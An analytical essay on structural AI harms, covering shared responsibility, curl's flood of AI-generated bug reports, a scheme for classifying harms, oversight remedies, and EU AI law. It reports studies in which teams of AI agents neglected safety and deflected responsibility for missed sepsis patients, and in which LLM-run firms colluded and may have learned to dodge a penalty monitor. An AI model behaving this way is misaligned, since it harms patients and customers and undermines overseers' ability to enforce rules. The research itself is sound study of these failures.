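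Young distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. Liability assigns blame for a past wrong to the person who committed it and usually clears everyone else. Under Young's social connection model, everyone who helps produce an unjust outcome by taking part in the process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and carries no blame, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise with others.

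Rent-setting software could fit this account if landlords used it separately and lawfully. The supplier would have the most power, the landlords would benefit, and the tenants would have the strongest interest in change. Young would give tenants some responsibility for changing the practice because victims often understand the problem best and have reason to organise. If landlords knowingly pool confidential data to avoid competing, however, some of them are liable in the ordinary way. Young wanted the social connection model to supplement liability for wrongdoing.

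The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects, in her foreword to Young's book, that Young excuses people too easily. If someone has a responsibility to help change something this year and does nothing, then by next year they have failed to do what they should have done, and others may blame them for it. This seems right, because otherwise a supplier could accept responsibility for the future every year and never have to account for the year before.

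### When AI agents leave safety to one another

Shared responsibility also has a practical weakness, because everyone may leave the work to somebody else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams of AI agents. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers. They used five Claude models, but all the agents in a given team ran on the same model, and none had a hostile role or a conflicting goal.

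In the first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set of 100 patients contained 28 with sepsis, so treating only the 27 needed to reach 95 per cent would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In the second task, they wrote a program to recommend news articles, and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation.

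Teams usually chose less safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 for the two others. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

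Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the agents' records. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Some agents said the problem was another agent's responsibility, argued that it did not need fixing, or said nothing. Each programmer had a reason to stay within its own part of the job, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also be dangerous.

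The table shows each arrangement's safety gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged across the models. Safety means the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | 26.4 | 1.5 |
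| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both the safety lead and the document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. This combination seems to matter, because telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably help, even though each had permission to fix what it found. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

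The evidence that diffusion caused the gap is good for the sepsis task but weak for the news task. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 in the sepsis task, but only from 12 to 10 in the news task. They also observed these behaviours without controlling them, so something else could have influenced both the behaviour and the result. The written specification barely changed how often agents tested the sepsis program. Instead, it seems to have made each programmer more cautious about its own part.

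They also tried ten consulting jobs, some of them ethically dubious, such as helping a client get around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent agent in charge of ethics raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. All the models came from one company. In the sepsis task, a program could also score perfectly on safety by treating everyone, so the safest arrangement is not necessarily the best. Still, the experiment gives a clear case of a result that no agent chose. The manager divided the job and each programmer did its part, but none of them decided that the hospital should miss more patients.

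### When "nobody intended it" is an excuse

Critics object that calling a harm unintended protects people who foresaw it or made money from it. China's one-child policy is an example from outside AI. Many families wanted a son, and some used selective abortion or abandoned their daughters, so by 2010 there were 118 boys born for every 100 girls. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials had anticipated the imbalance, went ahead with the policy, and stopped scholars from discussing it. It is also accurate to describe the imbalance as the sum of millions of family decisions, but that description makes it seem that nobody could have been expected to foresee it, and it leaves out the officials, who alone could have changed the policy.

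The objection is right that a lack of intention rules out only purpose. Those involved may still have acted knowingly, recklessly or negligently. People who use lack of intention as an excuse also tend to describe the harm at the level where it looks most accidental. A software supplier may truthfully say that no landlord wanted a housing shortage, when the issue is what the supplier knew about its own product.

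Profit is weaker evidence of fault than foresight. In the pricing experiments, a seller that had done nothing and known nothing could earn more because its rival's agent had become cautious. It may be fair to make such a seller return the money, but that is different from blaming it. But profit gives people a reason not to ask questions, so an investigator should check whether a firm that gained from a harm avoided finding out about it.

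Foresight can also be too vague to count for much. Almost anyone could have predicted that AI would sometimes raise prices, but that doesn't make every shopkeeper who uses it reckless. Recklessness depends on whether a person knew of a serious risk from a particular product and could have reduced it at a reasonable cost. Before selling a pricing agent, a supplier can test two copies against each other for 300 rounds, as Fish and colleagues did. If it knows of their results and skips the test, it is taking a risk with other people's money. A shopkeeper who relied on the chatbot's assurance is at most negligent, unless they later see similar results for their own agent and keep using it because profits are up.

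## Classifying a case and choosing the oversight it needs

Deciding who is at fault for a harm doesn't always prevent it from happening again. If a court fines one shopkeeper for choosing a pricing agent carelessly, the agents in other shops keep charging the same prices. To stop the overcharging, a regulator also needs to know which mechanism produced it.

### Five questions

The questions below draw on Merton, Boudon, Schelling and the later work on monoculture. No published scheme appears to combine them in this way.

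1. Could anyone have foreseen the harm from what people knew at the time? If not, the cause is ignorance, or a system too complex for anyone to predict.
2. Did the people who contributed to it foresee it? If they could have but didn't, look for error, habit, or an immediate interest or duty that kept them from asking.
3. Would a change by one person, firm or AI system have prevented most of the harm? If so, start with that actor.
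4. Did each actor's gain depend on what others chose? If each did better by the harmful choice whatever the others did, and all ended up worse off, it is a social dilemma. If each acted only once enough others had, it is a threshold effect.
5. Were the actors' choices or mistakes more alike than chance would explain? If so, look for a shared model or shared data.

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because the answers to questions 1 and 2 show whether more information could have helped, and question 3 may lead to a simple remedy. An investigator should still ask all five, because one harm can have several causes. Questions 1 and 2 need a separate answer for each actor and date, since a harm that would have surprised people in January may be widely known by June.

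Question 3 is about most of the harm, rather than all of it as in DeepMind's definition of structural risk, so that a dominant contributor is not overlooked.

### Bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations in phones, cars and other devices. A small team maintains it, led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg. People outside the team report possible security flaws, and the maintainers check each report. Finding a flaw used to take skill and time, so curl paid for good reports through a "bug bounty".

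AI upset this arrangement twice. During 2025, people sent in more and more reports of flaws that AI had invented. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one in which the faulty function, the crash and the record of the debugging session were all made up. curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. The reports then improved, but more of them arrived, and each takes hours or days to assess. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15 to 16 per cent now identified a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as before AI, and reports came in at about twice the 2025 rate.

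The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to get some rest. In October, they received about ten a day for several days, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. On 5 November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source programs sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be minor vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all, and found that the remaining one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about.

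The harm to classify is the overload. The reports themselves often make curl safer.

By 2026, anyone could have foreseen that overload. It was less obvious at the start of 2025, although there was some reason to expect it, since AI text was easy to produce and the bounty paid cash for reports. When the maintainers ended the bounty, they did not know whether that would stop the reports, so ignorance explains some of their early decisions, but not the later months. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the maintainers saw no end to the reports. A professional who reads Stenberg's blog knows about the queue, though someone sending a first report may not. Many of those involved therefore anticipated the overload without intending it.

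No single reporter could have prevented it. Even Anthropic probably couldn't have spared the maintainers much by withholding its 45 findings. Stenberg thinks other people with similar tools would have found the same problems and reported them separately. Also, a curl maintainer had signed the project up for the scan.

One actor, curl, could stop the overload immediately by refusing reports. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the relief the maintainers felt within days of doing so in July. Oddly, the harm would therefore not count as structural under a literal reading of DeepMind's counterfactual test, because its victims could have prevented it. But a permanent refusal would leave real flaws in billions of devices, so the test should ignore changes that replace one harm with another of similar size.

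The overload closely resembles a social dilemma. A reporter gains credit for a confirmed flaw, while the maintainers do most of the work. Stenberg quotes figures from the company Contrast Security for a scan of another large program. The scan produced 3,560 findings for $315, or about 9 cents each. Checking each finding for half an hour would cost $128,000 in total, or about $36 per finding.

The bounty was the clearest dilemma. Each person who sent in a junk report hoped for a payment, and together they ended the payments for everyone, including themselves. The later flood is better described as a composition effect in which most of the burden falls on the maintainers, since reporters may lose little more than a quick reply.

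Monoculture also contributed, because several people run the same tools on the same code and send the maintainers very detailed duplicates. Suppose 20 people each report ten flaws. The maintainers get 200 reports whether the tools all find the same ten flaws or find 200 different ones. Requiring people to use different tools would therefore make curl safer but would not reduce the maintainers' workload. A public list of known flaws would cut the reports to about ten if the tools all found the same flaws and everyone checked the list, but it would make no difference if every reported flaw was different.

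curl took a step in that direction on 26 October, when it began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. More than 90 per cent of recent submissions fall below high severity, and the more serious ones stay private. Stenberg's stated aim was to let outsiders help assess and fix the flaws, but a public record also lets reporters see what others have already found. curl has separately limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, a common rule similar to arXiv's cap on papers.

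The case also involved an ordinary error. Anthropic's scanner labeled 45 findings as vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only five, partly because they had recently raised their standard. Anthropic could correct much of this by itself. Better labels would save the maintainers time but would not give anyone a reason to send fewer reports, so the case needs at least two remedies.

### Overlaps, gaps and disagreements

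The curl case shows that the classes can overlap. They also don't cover every case. A lender whose high charges push borrowers into default may answer "no" to questions 4 and 5, and its mistake will look like an ordinary error unless someone asks a sixth question, whether acting on the forecast changed the outcome. Question 4 also has a third possible answer, which is that people are interdependent but not in a social dilemma. Drivers who crowd into the same side street are an example, because better information would help them.

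*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents involved, and whether the harm spreads to outsiders, instead of sorting risks into exclusive classes. It matches possible values on these dimensions to measures, much as the table below does. For example, it suggests that companies check who their customers are to address misuse, and that incentives be redesigned to address harms that fall on outsiders. But its intent dimension has only two values, "intentional" and "unintentional", so it groups harms that no one foresaw with harms that everyone foresaw. It also groups all multi-agent risks together, although a race, a cascade and a shared error need different remedies.

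Nobody seems to have tested whether two analysts would answer the five questions the same way. They would probably agree most often on question 5, because they can measure how often models make the same mistake. Question 2 depends on private emails and memories, and question 3 depends on what would have happened otherwise, as in Stenberg's guess about other reporters.

A simple test would be to have two analysts classify the same 50 cases separately and then compare their answers. Raw agreement can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. If each analyst answers "yes" to a question in 80 per cent of cases, they will agree 68 per cent of the time by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Actual agreement of 80 per cent would then be only 37.5 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Questions that score this low would need clearer wording before any regulator relied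 on them.

### Oversight for each mechanism

| Mechanism | Oversight | Possible side-effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Tests on whole groups of systems; gradual, reversible release | Useful products arrive later |
| Error | Independent review with power to delay | Staff leave safety to the reviewer |
| Immediate interest or basic values | An outside duty to assess later effects | Long reports that nobody uses |
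| Self-altering prediction | Trials that treat some people differently at random | Some people get the worse treatment |
| Social dilemma | Binding common rules, caps or charges | Small firms struggle with the cost |
| Tipping | Early monitoring, with a response agreed beforehand | A public warning sets off the change |
| Monoculture | Tests for shared errors; a requirement to use different models | Less accurate models |

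A regulator can't order a company to test for a danger nobody knows about, but it can require the company to look where surprises are likely, such as in groups of agents that have each passed their tests alone. It can also limit the damage, for example by requiring a gradual release. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10 per cent chance of including anyone affected, whereas a release to 30,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. A gradual release can therefore find faults that a trial of reasonable size would probably miss, as long as the company watches for them and can withdraw the product. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't withdraw the copies people already have.

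People who hold a false belief can't easily check it themselves, so someone else has to. That reviewer needs the authority to delay a release. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company released it anyway. Reviewers also need their own evidence, because several AI judges that share the developer's blind spots may all approve the same mistake.

An actor focused on a deadline or a duty may never consider the later effects of their work. More review of the present product won't help if the reviewer has the same deadline. Somebody with no stake in the launch should have a legal duty to ask about later effects and publish the answer. At Uber, that person might have considered the decision to restrict braking together with the evidence that operators were looking at their phones.

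The remedy for self-altering predictions is the randomised trial of lower charges described earlier. Few lenders will run one unless a regulator requires it, because it costs them some income.

Tipping needs early action because the change is fast and hard to reverse. *How are AI agents used?* gives an example of early monitoring. It tracked 177,436 software tools that let AI agents do things such as read files or send money. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI built similar tools into their own products four and eight months later. Monitoring public tools can therefore give months of warning. The UK's financial authorities took part in a trial that used this method to track payment tools.

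But counting users shows only how many people have acted, and gives little information about how close the rest are to their thresholds. Granovetter's two crowds look identical until someone breaks the first window. A regulator therefore also needs small experiments, and an agreement on what it will do when the number of users starts to rise.

Some regulators already watch for monoculture by monitoring how far important institutions depend on a few language models. This shows when institutions share a supplier, but not whether their models make the same errors, so the models also need to be tested together. Requiring institutions to use different models can reduce accuracy, so it suits finance better than hiring.

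### Why information is not enough in a social dilemma

Suppose a regulator explains to every firm in the layoff model how automation destroys their common market. The firms learn nothing, because the model already assumes that they understand this. In the earlier example, each of the seven firms still automates 65 per cent of its tasks.

Suppose the regulator charges $30 for each automated task, equal to the loss to the other six firms. Each firm subtracts the charge and its own $5 of lost sales from the $70 that AI saves it, so it automates (70 − 30 − 5)/100, or 35 per cent, of its tasks, which is the best level for the group. This works without firms becoming wiser or kinder, or trusting each other. A cap at 35 per cent would have the same effect, but the regulator must know these numbers roughly for either measure.

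*Institutional AI* compares written rules with enforced ones in simulated markets. Two firms run by language models repeatedly decide how much of several products to make, and they can raise their profits by dividing the market between them. The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times. With no rules, severe collusion appeared in 50 per cent of runs. Banning collusion in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When a separate program compared market results with published rules and imposed the stated penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs.

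The experiment supports a narrower point than the layoff model does. Colluding sellers escape a dilemma of their own at their customers' expense, so the experiment shows that agents may ignore a rule when breaking it is profitable. The program also judged the firms by their market results, and the researchers used the same results to measure success, so the agents may have learned partly to avoid whatever triggered a penalty.

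Information can still be enough in an assurance game, where each company wants to be careful as long as the others are. Setting a charge at the right level and catching those who evade it also require information.

### Systemic risk in EU law

Two European Union laws require companies to deal with "systemic risk", but neither uses the term quite as finance does. After the 2008 financial crisis, EU financial law defined it as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. That definition concerns the whole system, whichever bank the trouble starts in.

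Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks.

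A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can comply. It lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will give much attention to discrimination or false information.

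The Digital Services Act (DSA) starts from the number of people affected. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks in four areas: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and health and the protection of children. They must consider foreseeable as well as actual effects on rights, so this duty is close to the outside duty that immediate interest calls for, except that the platforms do the assessing themselves.

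Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act. They object that older or smaller models can also do widespread harm, and that a model can lose its classification when better ones appear, even though its risks haven't changed. They would define systemic risk separately from deciding which companies should have duties. Their definition would cover failures of one model, failures of several models together, and failures that arise when a model becomes part of a platform or a public institution.

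The table applies the two sets of duties to some of the harms described earlier.

| Harm | AI Act's systemic-risk duties | DSA's systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model makes the same error in many firms' products | Apply if the risk is specific to its advanced capabilities | Apply only where a very large platform uses it |
| Several modest hiring models reject the same people | Do not apply | Apply only where a very large platform runs them |
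| Developers cut testing to keep up with rivals | Apply indirectly, since all the leading developers have the same duties | Do not apply |
| A very large platform's choice of posts harms teenagers | Apply only if an advanced model contributes | Apply |

Both laws cover harms that no single provider causes, but mainly when one provider's assessment happens to include them. A hiring vendor cannot tell from its own records whether its rivals' models reject the same people. The AI Act's separate rules for hiring software also apply to one system at a time. To detect this pattern, a regulator would need the power to collect and compare decisions from several vendors.

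The AI Act does more to address the race between developers than its definition suggests. If every leading developer that sells in the EU has to do the same safety work, none falls behind the others by doing it. This helps only with the precautions the law requires, and a developer that doesn't sell in the EU doesn't have to take them.

The rules are still changing. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 and allowed the European Commission to fine their providers from August 2026. By June 2026, the threshold for training was under review. The Commission had also proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, that only its DSA staff carry out advance investigations of AI built into the largest platforms. That could work well if they examine the model and the platform together, because a recommendation system can spread one model's error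 to millions of people.

### What 272 experts thought

Regulators also have to decide which harms to address first. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put this question to 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Each expert rated those of the 24 risks that fell within their own field, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

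For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks and once assuming practical, affordable efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for four risks.

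| Risk | No new measures | Practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10 per cent. The experts evidently thought that racing was dangerous and that ordinary policy could reduce the danger considerably, which is encouraging for anyone who proposes common rules. But Saeri and colleagues point out that high figures also have more room to fall.

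Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks as if they were independent, because the catastrophes would probably have common causes. Under that assumption, 18 risks that each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one. Experts on a danger tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part in the study. The study also treated racing and dangerous capabilities as separate risks, although a race is one reason a company might release a dangerous model. We therefore can't tell from its figures how much of the total risk has structural causes.

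The experts mostly agreed on who is responsible. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the public were the most vulnerable and had much less responsibility. Saeri and colleagues interpret this as a collective-action problem, since a developer that slows down bears the losses while everyone else gets most of the benefit. They also worry that when many share responsibility, nobody may take it. Naming a safety lead reduced this problem in some teams of AI agents.

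The experts agreed much less in the middle of the scale. They reached consensus on 81 per cent of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14 per cent of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Analysts who use the five questions can likewise expect to agree easily about a dominant company and argue about everyone who contributed a little. More evidence might settle how vulnerable people are, but Saeri and colleagues think disputes over responsibility are largely about values.

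### Are structural risks from AI agents still theoretical?

In March 2026, *How are AI agents used?* called structural risks mostly theoretical. These risks come from large numbers of agents replacing people. Agents might overwhelm government websites or emergency telephone lines designed for humans, all withdraw money from a bank at once, or make web content less varied.

The claim was reasonable for bank runs and failing emergency lines. It looks weaker for overload, because the surge of good but unmanageable reports at curl began that same month. In an informal poll, people from 27 other software projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same thing. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that large projects were the worst affected and that burnout was now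 their maintainers' main concern.

People start most of these scans and send in the results, so a defender of the claim could fairly reply that this is not purely a risk from agents. But the mechanism is the same as in the paper's example of government websites, where software produces requests far faster than people can deal with them. The paper's figures suggest that agents will do more of this without help. Tools that let agents change things, rather than read or analyse them, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

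### When a remedy might backfire

The economist Albert Hirschman warned in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) that "perverse effects" are a stock argument against reform. Over two centuries, opponents of the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state each predicted that the change would achieve the opposite of its aim. Hirschman accepted that this sometimes happens, but the argument is attractive because it lets people share a reformer's goal and still oppose every step towards it. He also described a "futility" argument, that a reform will change nothing, and a "jeopardy" argument, that it will endanger earlier gains. Critics sometimes use both the perversity and futility arguments against the same reform, although it can't both make matters worse and change nothing.

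The warning matters here because opponents of AI rules can draw on a list of unintended harms to predict that a rule will backfire. These predictions should meet the same standard as claims about AI. Anyone who makes one should name the people whose choices would change, explain why, and estimate the size of the effect relative to the rule's benefit.

Some side-effects pass that test. A diversity rule could force the ten employers in the earlier hiring example to give up an accurate shared model and go back to less accurate separate ones. Wrongful rejections would rise fivefold, although almost nobody would be rejected by all ten.

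A remedy for one mechanism can also strengthen another. If every developer must pay $10 million for an audit, a company with $10 billion in revenue will hardly notice, while one with $20 million may close. A uniform audit rule meant to slow a race could therefore increase monoculture by leaving customers with fewer models. A regulator can reduce this effect by making the audit depend on a model's capability or number of users. A public warning about a possible bank run is even riskier because it can cause the run.

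Other predictions turn out to be wrong or hard to judge. The quality of reports to curl rose after it ended its bounty, though a critic of the decision might have expected skilled researchers to leave and quality to fall. The rise doesn't prove that ending the payments was harmless, because Stenberg, in etn.se's *New problem*, gives most of the credit to better AI tools, and many other projects saw the same improvement.

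Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts about the costs and side-effects of possible measures, so the study can't settle such arguments. Trying a measure for a fixed period can help. curl's pause had an end date, and the maintainers published an account of the pause. They reported no emergencies and a much happier team, but did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from flaws going unreported for a month.
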